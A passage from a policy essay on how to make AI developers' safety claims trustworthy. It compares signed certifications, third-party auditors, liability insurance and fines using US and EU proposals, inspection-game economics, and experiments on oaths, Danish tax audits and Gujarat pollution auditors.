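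By December 4, Trahan had published her revision, and Obernolte had not formally joined it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revision with two new rival bills. Trahan's version still relies on IVOs and sets no binding federal safety standards, but it no longer overrides stronger state laws. The July text would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting about catastrophic risk, which would probably have prevented the Illinois audit.

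Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses IVOs, but would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, inside or outside the company. The Secretary of Commerce could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills, though most of it would take effect only after 18 months. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

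Developers have also agreed to hire auditors without a law requiring it. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September and accepted deadlines for it in December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that by December 31 each company will hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a plan for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due a month later, after the auditors have been hired. Each company also aims to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by the end of January, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

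According to The Next Web, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested in November that developers agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that passing each limit should require showing that safeguards are adequate. The strength of such a rule would depend heavily on whether the developer or an outsider judged that adequacy.

### Certificates that help in court

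Some state bills offer developers legal protection for outside certification instead of requiring it. California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have shielded developers from liability for harm if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the Attorney General. It failed in the 2026 session. Connecticut enacted a milder version in the spring as a multiyear pilot. Its consumer protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs), whose certification will help a company in court but not fully protect it. AI Frontiers also reports that Virginia has told a state commission to study the model.

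A voluntary scheme has to reward developers for taking part, but the reward can weaken the check. Under SB 813, developers would have paid for a certificate to avoid lawsuits, so the certifier most valuable to them would have been the most lenient one that kept its accreditation. Victims would have lost their claim against the developer even if the certificate was wrong. Connecticut's design is safer in this respect because a court can still find a certified company at fault. The FRONTIER Act gives immunity to the IVO but not to the developer, so developers would still prefer a lenient verdict but would gain less from it.

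### The European Union's mixture

The EU's AI Act combines signed self-declarations with outside assessment. Most providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, check their own compliance and then sign a declaration of conformity. The declaration gives the signer's name and position and states that the provider alone is responsible. Outside assessors, called notified bodies, mainly assess some biometric systems and products such as medical devices, for which EU law often already required outside assessment. These rules were due to start applying in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

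The bioweapon claim would fall under separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Their providers must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but the Act does not require them to sign a declaration of conformity or hire an auditor. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which calls for independent outside evaluators. The code makes exceptions when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or when a company has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one.

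The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine a provider for intentional or negligent breaches, including giving misleading information in response to a Commission request. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €50 billion in turnover could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The EU thus requires a named person to sign claims about job-screening software but not claims about catastrophic risk, for which it relies on larger fines and on punishing negligence.

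### Who chooses the auditor?

AI Frontiers objects that under the FRONTIER Act and similar schemes, developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. An IVO known for refusing certification may soon lose its clients, and because there are so few very large developers, losing even one could cost it a large share of its income. Experiments with auditors of industrial pollution support this concern. The July bill bars compliance auditors from accepting fees that depend on their findings, but it leaves IVOs' conflicts of interest to later regulations. Even a flat fee does not solve the problem, because the developer can decline to renew the contract.

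Supporters can point to several safeguards. An IVO depends on its licence as well as its clients, the government sees its report as soon as the developer does, and the Under Secretary can order another assessment to check the findings. Fathom welcomed the bill as a step towards a competitive market of verifiers. Competition would raise standards if developers wanted a verifier that customers and regulators trusted, but would lower them if developers mainly wanted to pass.

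The essay proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. Before selling a policy, an insurer would have to assess the developer's models and safeguards, and it could charge more for weak safeguards or refuse coverage. If its assessment was too lenient, it would have to pay the resulting claims. By contrast, an IVO under the July bill would collect its fee either way and have immunity if disaster followed.

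Insurance could also discourage false claims. An officer usually signs a company's application for liability cover, and an insurer can often cancel a policy obtained through a material misstatement. A developer that lied about its virology test would risk losing its cover, and no prosecutor would have to prove what an executive believed. Lawmakers would have to limit this remedy, though, or the victims of an uninsured developer would bear the losses themselves.

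An insurer cares only about losses it might have to cover. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in harm, and the policy pays at most $1 billion. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the insurer's expected payout is only $1 million. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit would cost at least $1 million, so the insurer would gain little or nothing by buying one, even if it eliminated the risk. The same gap between expected harm and expected payout would exist for any catastrophe that exceeds the policy limit. A higher compulsory limit would narrow the gap, if insurers were willing to offer one.

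Insurers also usually set prices from past claims, and there is no record of AI catastrophes. A lenient insurer could collect premiums for years before learning that it had misjudged the risk, and developers would have good reason to choose it over a stricter rival. Policies often exclude war and terrorism, so lawmakers would have to forbid that exclusion for the bioweapon risk to be covered. A liability policy pays only when the developer is legally responsible, which may be hard to prove if a terrorist used the model along with many other sources.

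Insurance therefore seems better suited to frequent, moderate losses than to the catastrophes these bills address. A simpler remedy for the conflict of interest would be for the state to assign auditors instead of letting developers choose them. Illinois already lets its emergency management agency charge large developers for the cost of running the Act, and a similar levy could pay the auditors. The SAFE AI Act would use government evaluators instead of private auditors. These evaluators would not depend on developers' fees, but the government would have to compete with AI companies to hire people with the necessary expertise.

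## What economic models predict

Signatures and audits work only if they change what developers do. Simple economic models describe how a developer would respond to them if it cared only about money. Real companies have other motives, but the models show which rules would leave a selfish developer free to lie. The dollar amounts and probabilities in the examples are invented unless a source is named.

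### When a lie pays

The economist Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people break the law when they expect to be better off by doing so. That assumption underlies the earlier rule that a lie is profitable when the gain *G* exceeds *p* × *F*, the chance of punishment times the penalty. In Becker's formula, offenders keep the gain even after a conviction. A developer that gains $100 million from a false claim would therefore net $99 million even if it were certain to pay California's maximum fine of $1 million for one violation.

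Daily fines and prison change the result in different ways.

| Penalty | Gain from the lie | Cost of the penalty | Chance of punishment needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fine of $1 million | $100 million | $1 million | No chance is high enough |
| $1 million a day for 200 days | $100 million | $200 million | Above 50% |
| $1 million a day for 400 days | $100 million | $400 million | Above 25% |
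| Five years in prison for an executive who owns 2% of the company | $2 million | $100 million | Above 2% |

A daily fine grows until the lie is detected, which partly makes up for slow detection. But the gain from the lie may grow too. If the lie brings in more than $1 million a day, a fine of $1 million a day will always total less than the gain.

Prison changes the calculation because the executive bears the whole sentence but receives only part of the gain. Becker converted a prison sentence into money by adding lost earnings to the value the prisoner puts on lost freedom, so by this measure a sentence costs high earners more. The executive in the table earns $10 million a year and would pay another $10 million to avoid each year in prison. A founder who owned 20% of the company would gain $20 million from the same lie, and the chance of punishment would have to exceed 20% to deter the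 founder. The actual chance may be far lower if prosecutors have to prove what the founder knew. Companies can also weaken the deterrent by paying people more to take the risk of signing.

*F* includes all the developer's losses when the lie comes out, such as those from departing customers and investor lawsuits. A developer with a reputation to protect may therefore be honest even where fines are trivial. Coffee (2022) argues that fines for corporate crime often fall short on their own, because even record fines seldom move a company's share price and companies can easily absorb them as a cost of doing business.

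In the formula, doubling the probability of punishment, *p*, has exactly the same effect as doubling the penalty, *F*. Judges often say that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, but Becker showed that this is true only for offenders who like risk. Severity deters more for those who dislike it. If offenders are indifferent to risk, a government could save money by catching very few of them and imposing enormous penalties. This assumes that inspectors work just as hard when penalties rise and that companies can pay.

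### Why a bigger penalty may not reduce lying

In the inspection game, the inspector decides whether to look, which removes the first of those assumptions. Let *c* be the cost of an inspection and *B* the inspector's benefit from catching a lie, such as professional credit or harm prevented. *B* is larger than *c*, and an inspection always exposes a lie. Unlike in Becker's formula, a developer caught lying loses its gain and also pays the penalty, as if the inspector had blocked the release.

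| | Inspector checks | Inspector does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Developer lies | Developer −*F*, inspector *B* − *c* | Developer *G*, inspector 0 |
| Developer is honest | Developer 0, inspector −*c* | Developer 0, inspector 0 |

In equilibrium, where neither the developer nor the inspector can gain by changing its behaviour alone, both act unpredictably. If the developer always lied, the inspector would always check, and the developer would then do better by being honest. But if the developer were always honest, the inspector would stop checking, and the developer would then do better by lying.

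Suppose the inspector checks a share *i* of claims. Lying earns the developer (1 − *i*) × *G* − *i* × *F* on average, and honesty earns nothing. The developer is indifferent between them when these are equal, which gives

*i* = *G* / (*G* + *F*)

Now suppose the developer lies a share *s* of the time. Checking earns the inspector *s* × *B* − *c* on average, and not checking earns nothing, so the inspector is indifferent when

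*s* = *c* / *B*

In this example, a developer gains $100 million from an undetected lie and pays a $100 million penalty if caught. Each inspection costs the inspector $1 million, and catching a lie brings the inspector a benefit of $10 million. The inspector then checks half of all claims, and the developer lies 10% of the time. If lawmakers raise the penalty to $900 million, the inspection rate falls to 10%, but the developer still lies 10% of the time.

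The penalty doesn't appear in the formula for how often developers lie. If it rose and the inspector still checked half of all claims, developers would stop lying. The inspector would then be spending $1 million per check to find nothing, and would check less often until lying became worthwhile again. The political scientist Tsebelis (1990) reached the same conclusion about crime and policing, and argued that it held under a wide variety of conditions. He found the same result in two more complicated models in *Penalty and Crime* (Tsebelis, 1993), which also discusses rival models with different results.

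In this game, the way to reduce lying is to make inspections cheaper or to make catching a lie more valuable to the verifier. Halving the inspection cost to $500,000 would halve the rate of lying to 5%. Cheap automated tests would lower the inspection cost, and the FRONTIER Act's threat to revoke the licence of a verifier that passes an unsafe model would make catching a lie more valuable.

The result does not hold in several situations that matter for AI. One is when the developer keeps its gain after the inspector catches it. The developer then nets *G* − *F* from an exposed lie, so with a $100 million gain and a $1 million fine it always lies, no matter how often the inspector checks. Raising the fine above $100 million would cut the rate of lying from 100% to *c*/*B*, and increases beyond that would have no effect. The maximum fines in state AI laws are far below $100 million, so higher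 fines could still greatly reduce lying when a lie is worth that much.

The penalty may also affect what the inspector gains. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent* (2016) calls Tsebelis's result misleading for this kind of reason, since the two sides' payoffs are not independent, particularly in tax evasion. A tax authority that collects the fines has more reason to inspect when they rise. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), which models audits of whether AI companies have removed people's data from their models, also counts fines as income for the auditor. If *B* rises with *F*, a higher penalty does reduce lying. Similarly, in an older version of the game, described in *A quantum extension to inspection game* (2015), an employer who catches a worker shirking keeps the worker's wage, and a higher wage makes both inspections and shirking rarer.

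An inspector can also escape the problem by committing in advance. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive inspection games*, showed that if the inspector publicly commits to the same random schedule, the other side obeys the law instead of sometimes breaking it. The inspector can no longer relax when everyone seems honest. A higher penalty then becomes useful because it lowers the inspection rate the inspector has to promise. Illinois's annual audit requirement is such a commitment, but it fixes only how often auditors come, so an auditor who expects to find nothing can still do shallow work.

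People may not behave as the theory predicts. According to a review of laboratory experiments in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), harsher punishment reduces inspection, as predicted, but also deters offenders more than the equilibrium implies.

Auditors can also be corrupted, and the effect of a penalty then depends on who receives it. Spengler (2012) modelled bribery with a briber, an official and an inspector. A higher penalty on the briber led to fewer bribes but more completed corrupt deals, because officials became more willing to do what they were bribed to do. A higher penalty on the official led to fewer completed deals. The model is a reason to doubt that punishing only the developer would keep auditors honest, although an auditor who is lenient to keep a client's business is not quite the same as a bribed official.

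### What a passed audit is worth

The basic inspection game assumes perfect inspections. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) reviews research on inspectors who miss violations and accuse innocent people. To see how both errors affect an AI audit, suppose auditors examine 1,000 safety claims, of which 10% are false, and they catch 75% of the false claims and wrongly fail 5% of the true ones.

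| | Fails the audit | Passes the audit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| True claims | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Of the 120 claims that fail, only 75 (62.5%) are false. Of the 880 that pass, 25 (about 2.8%) are false. A customer who knew only that a claim had passed could lower their estimate of the chance that it was false from 10% to about 2.8%. A regulator that treated every failure as proof of a false claim would be wrong more than a third of the time.

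These results depend heavily on how many claims were false to begin with, even if the auditors are equally skilled.

| False claims before the audit | Failures that are correct | Passed claims that are still false |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 62.5% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 94% | 21% |

If half of all claims are false, a claim that passes the test still has about a one-in-five chance of being false, so a pass could easily give the public false assurance. If only 1% are false, most claims that fail the test are true, and developers have a fair case for a second test before anyone penalises them. An auditor usually doesn't know which situation applies.

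Audits that wrongly fail honest developers also weaken deterrence. Suppose a lie is worth $100 million, every failed audit brings a $140 million fine, and audits fail 75% of liars and 5% of honest developers. A liar then expects to pay $105 million in fines, and an honest developer $7 million. Lying adds only $98 million in expected fines, which is less than the lie is worth. If honest developers never failed, lying would add the full $105 million, enough to deter it.

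An auditor's chance of catching a fault depends on where the auditor looks as well as on skill. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who examines 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a fault in an inspected control 80% of the time. The chance of catching one particular faulty control is 40% × 80%, or 32%. Over three annual audits it rises to about 69%, assuming a new selection each year and independent mistakes. An auditor who returned to the same eight controls would never find a fault in the other twelve, such as disabled bioweapon filters on a contractor platform. Choosing the riskiest controls first, or automating the checks to cover all 20, would help more than adding another year.

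### The incentive not to look

A law that punishes only knowingly false safety claims can make it profitable for a developer to avoid testing its model. Suppose a developer thinks there is a one-in-five chance that its new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and a $1 million test would show whether it could. Releasing the model with a claim that it is safe is worth $100 million, but the penalty for lying is so heavy that the developer would admit the danger and abandon the release if the test found it.

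If the developer runs the test, it can expect 80% × $100 million − $1 million, or $79 million. If it doesn't, it expects the full $100 million, since it can truthfully say it knows of no danger. It therefore gains $21 million by not testing. If the expected penalty for lying were only $10 million, a developer that found the danger would lie about it, so testing would be worth $97 million and the gain from not testing would fall to $3 million. A harsher penalty for lying thus gives the developer more reason not to test.

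Lawmakers can change the developer's choice by requiring the test, having an outsider run one, or doing both. In the table, the fine for skipping a required test is $50 million and the state discovers half of all violations. The outside test finds 75% of dangerous models and blocks their release.

| Rule | Developer tests | Developer does not test |
|---|---|---|
| Only knowing lies are punished | $79 million | $100 million |
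| Duty to test | $79 million | $75 million |
| Outside test | $79 million | $85 million |
| Duty to test and outside test | $79 million | $60 million |

The duty to test is enough to make the developer run its own test. The outside test is not enough to make the developer do this, but it stops most dangerous models even if the developer doesn't know they are dangerous. The duty should be fairly easy to enforce because real tests leave dated records, but a developer can satisfy it with a weak test. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a position paper, argues that developers already design their evaluations to confirm that a model is ready to launch rather than to find as many failures as possible.

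The Sarbanes-Oxley certifications of controls and the reasonableness test in California's SB 53 both work partly as a duty to investigate. But SB 53's maximum fine for one violation would not outweigh the $21 million gained from ignorance in this example.

The calculation leaves out the possibility that the developer may be able to fix what it finds, which is a good reason to test. If $5 million of extra filters would make a dangerous model safe to release, testing is worth $98 million and ignorance only $2 million. A developer also has more reason to test if it expects to pay for any harm its model causes. The incentive not to test is therefore strongest for dangers that nobody knows how to fix and that the developer would not have to pay for.

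A company can benefit from not knowing about its employees' crimes even when ignorance is no legal defence. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) examines companies that are liable for these crimes whether or not managers knew about them. Monitoring reduces a company's expected penalties by deterring some employees, but it also increases them by producing evidence of the crimes that still happen.

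Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, describe a company whose employees commit five offences if nobody monitors them. The government detects one in five, so the company expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, employees commit only three offences, but the government detects half of them, so the company expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring. It therefore chooses not to monitor, however large the fine. One of their examples of monitoring is a securities firm that records its brokers' phone calls. An AI developer's logs similarly help it catch misuse but can also be used against it.

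The result changes if the company pays only when it has failed to monitor. If the fine is twice the cost of monitoring, a company that monitors avoids liability and spends half of what it would otherwise expect to pay. Arlen and Kraakman prefer a mixed system, with high penalties that are reduced, but not eliminated, for companies that monitor, investigate and report. A court must be able to determine what counts as adequate monitoring, which would be difficult for AI without agreed testing standards. Arlen and Kraakman argue that even a badly specified duty to monitor would produce some monitoring, whereas liability without such a duty may produce none.

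Their model concerns crimes by employees rather than false safety claims. A closer parallel may be a 1995 study by Chu and Qian, summarised in Kraakman's *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (1998). If a company is liable only when its employee was negligent, it has a strong incentive to withhold evidence of that negligence from the court. A company that is liable only for knowing lies has a similar reason to avoid written warnings.

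*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports evidence from cyber insurance that companies do this in practice, concealing the findings of investigations to avoid creating proof of negligence, and predicts the same in AI. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbours, which protect companies from some liability for what they report. A safe harbour reduces the legal risk of investigating, but if it also covers the original misconduct, it weakens the penalty for that misconduct.

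Outside reviewers solve the problem only if the developer can't suppress what they find. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing assessors inside AI companies and accepts that they may discover and disclose wrongdoing. To reassure developers, it suggests contracts that let developers withdraw before the assessors publish. A developer could then leave as soon as the findings looked bad. The clause would be less harmful if the assessors could at least announce that the developer had withdrawn.

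### When the harm is too large to pay for

Governments can also make developers pay for the harm their models cause, which would give them a reason to be careful whatever they had signed. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, analysed when this fails. In his model, a company chooses its spending on care, *x*, to minimise

*x* + *r*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

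where *r*(*x*) is the chance of an accident, which falls as the company spends more on care. The harm from an accident is *h*, the company's assets are *y*, and *q* is the chance that victims sue. The term min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the assets, because a company can't pay more than it has. Society would want the company to minimise *x* + *r*(*x*) × *h* instead. The two goals match only if the company can pay for all the harm and victims are certain to sue.

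For a catastrophe, the developer's expected loss could be much smaller than the total expected harm. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of contributing to a pandemic that does $1 trillion in damage, and safeguards costing $200 million a year would remove the risk. The safeguards prevent $1 billion in expected harm a year, so they are worth buying. But if the developer has $100 billion in assets and victims have an even chance of bringing a claim, its own expected loss is only $50 million a year, so it saves money by leaving the safeguards out.

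Richer developers have more to lose, but much of their wealth is in their share price, which could collapse after a catastrophe. Victims may also struggle to bring a claim. Shavell notes that injurers can avoid being sued when harm is hard to trace or is spread over many people, and both could be true of a pandemic started with a model's help.

Because of the same limit, the state cannot deter lying by catching few liars and punishing them enormously. If it could prove only one lie in 1,000, deterring a lie worth $100 million would take a penalty of more than $100 billion, which the developer in this example could not pay.

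Shavell found that safety regulation does better than liability when companies' assets or the chance of a lawsuit are low enough. But because the regulator doesn't know each company's risks, it sets one standard for all, which is too strict for the safer companies and too lax for the more dangerous ones. Using both methods is usually best, since liability leads the riskier companies to take more care than the standard requires. If liability is weak enough, though, it adds nothing to regulation. A companion paper, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983), concludes that activities with significant health or environmental hazards should generally be regulated directly.

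Liability does have a cost advantage. Shavell (2012) points out that courts examine a company's conduct under negligence law only after harm occurs, whereas regulators must check companies that never hurt anyone. This is a good reason to wait for harm when accidents are common, small and easy to trace, but a poor one when the first accident could kill thousands of people and bankrupt the company responsible. SB 1047's final text would nevertheless have made the state wait for harm or an imminent threat before imposing most fines.

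## Experiments on oaths, audits and auditors

In the economic models, the developer lies whenever it benefits from lying. Many people don't, and researchers have run experiments to find out what makes people more honest. The participants were students, online workers, taxpayers and factories, not executives of large companies, so the results apply only partly to AI developers.

### Where to put the signature

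In 2012 Lisa Shu and four colleagues claimed in *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports* that people were more honest if they signed a declaration at the top of a form, before filling it in, than if they signed in the usual place at the bottom. They argued that signing first makes people think about ethics before they have a chance to cheat. Two of their experiments were laboratory studies with 101 and 60 participants, and the third involved 13,488 car insurance customers who had to report their mileage. Governments around the world spent time and money trying to apply the idea.

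Signing first does not seem to reduce cheating. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six new studies with 5,794 participants, none of which showed a reduction. One of the six repeated the first laboratory experiment with 1,235 people. All five of the original researchers were co-authors of the paper.

The team also reexamined the insurance data. Before the experiment began, cars in the group that signed at the bottom had been driven about 15,000 more miles on average than cars in the other group. Random assignment should almost never produce such a gap between groups of that size. In August 2021 the blog Data Colada published evidence that someone had fabricated the mileage data, and the journal retracted the paper on September 13, according to Mazar (2023), one of the paper's authors.

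The new studies mainly compared two places to sign. As Kristal and colleagues stress, the studies provide little evidence on whether signing is better than not signing. One new study and one original study included people who signed nothing, and they were about as honest as those who signed at the bottom. An unpublished experiment by the original researchers found that people who signed first were more honest than people given no declaration. Someone drafting a safety certificate can put the signature line anywhere, but needs other evidence to decide whether to include one.

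### Lying after a solemn oath

In *Truth-telling under Oath*, Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2019) compared people who had sworn to tell the truth with people who had not. Participants in a French laboratory played a game in pairs. A computer rolled a die and showed the result only to the "sender", who then reported a number to the "receiver", truthfully or not. The receiver chose a number, and both players' pay depended on whether it matched the roll. Some lies would help both players if the receiver believed them, while others would help the sender at the receiver's expense. The receiver could not tell whether the sender was lying, and there was no penalty for lying.

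Before the game, the researchers invited half of the 240 senders to sign a "solemn oath" to tell the truth, and 115 of the 120 agreed. The researchers also varied the instructions, giving half the senders a neutral description of the game and telling the rest that sending a false number was lying.

With the neutral instructions, senders lied in 34.2% of their messages without the oath and 30.4% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the instructions called a false message a lie, the oath cut lying from 25.4% to 17.1%. The lie most like a false safety claim raised the sender's pay by 5% and cut the receiver's by a quarter. With the instructions that used the word "lie", the oath reduced lies of this kind from 35.0% to 16.7%.

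Each sender in this experiment made four decisions, only one of which counted for pay. The oath had a larger effect in a second version, where each sender made a single decision that always counted. There it reduced lying from 43.9% to 27.3% with neutral instructions and from 33.3% to 12.7% with blunt ones.

Decision times may help explain why the instructions mattered. In the first version, senders who lied after neutral instructions took a median of 37 seconds to decide under oath and 31 seconds without one. Jacquemet and colleagues infer that these senders knew they were lying and hesitated, but thought the rules of the game allowed it.

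An executive could reason in the same way if every rival reports the easier version of a virology test. A certificate could make that harder by stating that choosing the easier version without disclosing it counts as a false statement. The executive would also be unable to defend the reported result by arguing that it was literally true.

### Which wording works

*I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024) tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then reported their earnings and paid a 35% tax on the amount they reported. The tax went to the Red Cross, and participants could keep more by reporting less, with no risk of punishment. Most groups promised to be honest, in varying words, and one group made no promise.

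| What the oath said | Share of true income reported | People who under-reported |
|---|---|---|
| No oath | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| A plain promise to give honest information | 85.0% | 27.5% |
| A promise about the specific figure, "my final income from the sorting task" | 89.7% | 18.5% |
| A plain promise, plus a statement that misreporting is forbidden | 89.4% | 21.5% |
| A plain promise, plus a statement that dishonesty takes money from the Red Cross | 88.5% | 22.2% |
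| A promise "upon my honor" | 84.5% | 28.1% |
| A plain promise, plus "I am an honest person" | 84.7% | 27.8% |
| A promise made to earn fellow citizens' trust | 82.7% | 28.8% |

Ten of the 21 oaths produced a statistically reliable increase in honesty, estimated at 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The most effective oaths made clear what honesty required, either by naming the exact figure or by stating that misreporting broke the rules. Appeals to honour, character and trust had little effect.

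The ranking is less certain than the table suggests. The plain promise was slightly better than no oath, and no other wording reliably beat it once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Behavioural scientists, finance workers, members of the public and AI models tried to predict the results, but none of these groups picked out the best oath.

How people made the promise mattered less than its content. On average, retyping an oath worked about as well as ticking a box. With the most successful wording, however, people who retyped the oath reported 92.4% of their income, compared with 86.9% for people who ticked a box. Swearing immediately before reporting income worked slightly better than swearing before the sorting task, but the difference was smaller than the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful.

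For AI, these results support using an oath about particular facts, such as which version of the model staff tested and what it scored, rather than a general declaration of responsibility. Specific wording also suits perjury law better.

### A promise without a penalty

In all of these oath experiments, participants who lied broke a promise but faced no legal penalty. Outside the laboratory, breaking an oath usually carries such a penalty. Witnesses in court risk prosecution as well as a bad conscience, which makes it hard to tell how much the promise contributes, as Scientific American's *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior* notes. Zickfeld and colleagues considered adding conditions such as punishment to their study, but dropped them because the design could not separate their effect from the oath's.

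The effect of a promise can be added to the earlier rule for when lying pays. Let *M* be the amount of money that would just make up for the discomfort of breaking one's word. A person then lies only if

*G* > *p* × *F* + *M*

In the tax game, the expected penalty, *p* × *F*, was zero. The average participant earned 49 pence and so could gain about 17 pence by reporting nothing. More than two-thirds reported honestly even without an oath, so *M* was already above zero for many people. The oath seems to have raised *M* for some of the others.

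These results don't show whether *M* would be large enough to matter when a lie is worth millions. An oath that outweighs 17 pence might have no effect on an executive whose shares would rise by $2 million. However, a promise might have more effect on an executive, who signs a public document and has colleagues who know the truth. The signature might also become routine by the tenth quarterly report, which the tax game couldn't test because it measured honesty within minutes of the promise.

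Participants in these games also knew the truth when they made their reports, which an executive often doesn't, so the results apply to lies but not to careless or honest errors.

### Danish taxpayers and the threat of an audit

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports a Danish income tax experiment with real incomes and real penalties. The representative sample included 42,784 taxpayers, according to *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, NBER's summary of the research. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the other half. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves. It told some that an audit was certain and others that the chance was one in two.

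The first round of audits in Denmark measured how much income people had been hiding. Employers and banks there report wages and interest directly to the tax authority, and *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* found that evasion on such income was close to zero. Nearly all the evasion involved income that taxpayers reported themselves, such as earnings from self-employment. Overall evasion was modest because third parties report most income in Denmark. NBER attributes the low evasion more to this reporting than to any moral reluctance to cheat.

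Both earlier audits and threatening letters led people to report more of their own income the following year. Neither had a detectable effect on income that third parties reported, where there was little evasion left to find. Of these experiments, the letters come closest to a direct test of deterrence, because they raised only the chance of detection, *p*, and left the legal penalty, *F*, unchanged. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a larger *F* would have worked as well.

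The comparison between kinds of income is weaker evidence than the letters, because nobody assigned third-party reporting at random, and people with self-employment income may differ from wage earners in other ways. Auditors also miss cash payments that leave no record, and employers don't report them either, so the true gap in evasion between the two kinds of income may be even wider.

Most AI safety claims are like self-reported income, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence. A regulator could arrange for third parties to report some of it. For example, a cloud company could report how much computing power a developer had used in training, and an outside laboratory could send a model's virology test scores to the regulator before the developer saw them. This would work best for facts that outsiders learn in their normal business, as an employer knows what it pays. Outsiders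 wouldn't normally know whether a safety team had objected to a release.

An audit threat also works differently on a company. A taxpayer who receives a letter threatening an audit usually knows what they left out and can correct it alone, but the head of an AI company may have to search for the errors first. That could make the threat more useful, because the search would also uncover honest mistakes. For example, Anthropic found a fourth security incident while preparing material for METR.

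### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that might pollute heavily must hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. Before 2009 the arrangement closely resembled current proposals for AI, since each plant chose and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, auditors needed technical qualifications and a certificate from the regulator, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose the certificate for a false report.

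The audits were nevertheless close to worthless, as the regulator, the auditors and the plants all privately agreed. The average plant paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but taking the required measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors evidently saved money by skipping some of them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. The sample was all 473 plants subject to this kind of audit in two industrial regions. For a randomly chosen half of them, the researchers made four changes:

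- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a common pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
- Engineering colleges remeasured a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit depending on how closely their readings matched the colleges' measurements.

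Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some plants under the old system. For fine particles from boilers, auditors there had reported 7% of plants above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. Auditors had put 73% of readings just under the limit, but only 19% of the rechecked readings fell in that range. Some plants turned out to be much cleaner than reported, which suggests that auditors were making up readings that would pass rather than taking measurements and adjusting them.

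Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. Because the same firms reported differently under different incentives, the result doesn't depend on better auditors having joined the new scheme.

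About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, where a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could also have been chance.

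The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, and many stayed above the limit. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. The regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the study, so they had good reason to take it seriously. Honest audits changed the plants' behaviour because the regulator was likely to act on them.

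The researchers introduced the changes as a package and cannot say how much each one contributed. Paying for accuracy may have mattered, because reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began. The changes also depend on each other. An auditor with a fixed fee could still take a bribe if there were no rechecks, and an auditor facing rechecks could still attract clients by being lenient if plants chose their own auditors.

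### From 473 plants to a handful of developers

The most worrying result for AI is that Gujarat's old system did not stop auditors from pleasing the plants that hired them, even though it had qualifications, rotation and the threat of losing a certificate. Illinois and the July text of the FRONTIER Act would also let developers choose their auditors, and the Act's threat to revoke a verifier's licence would deter little if nobody repeated the verifier's work.

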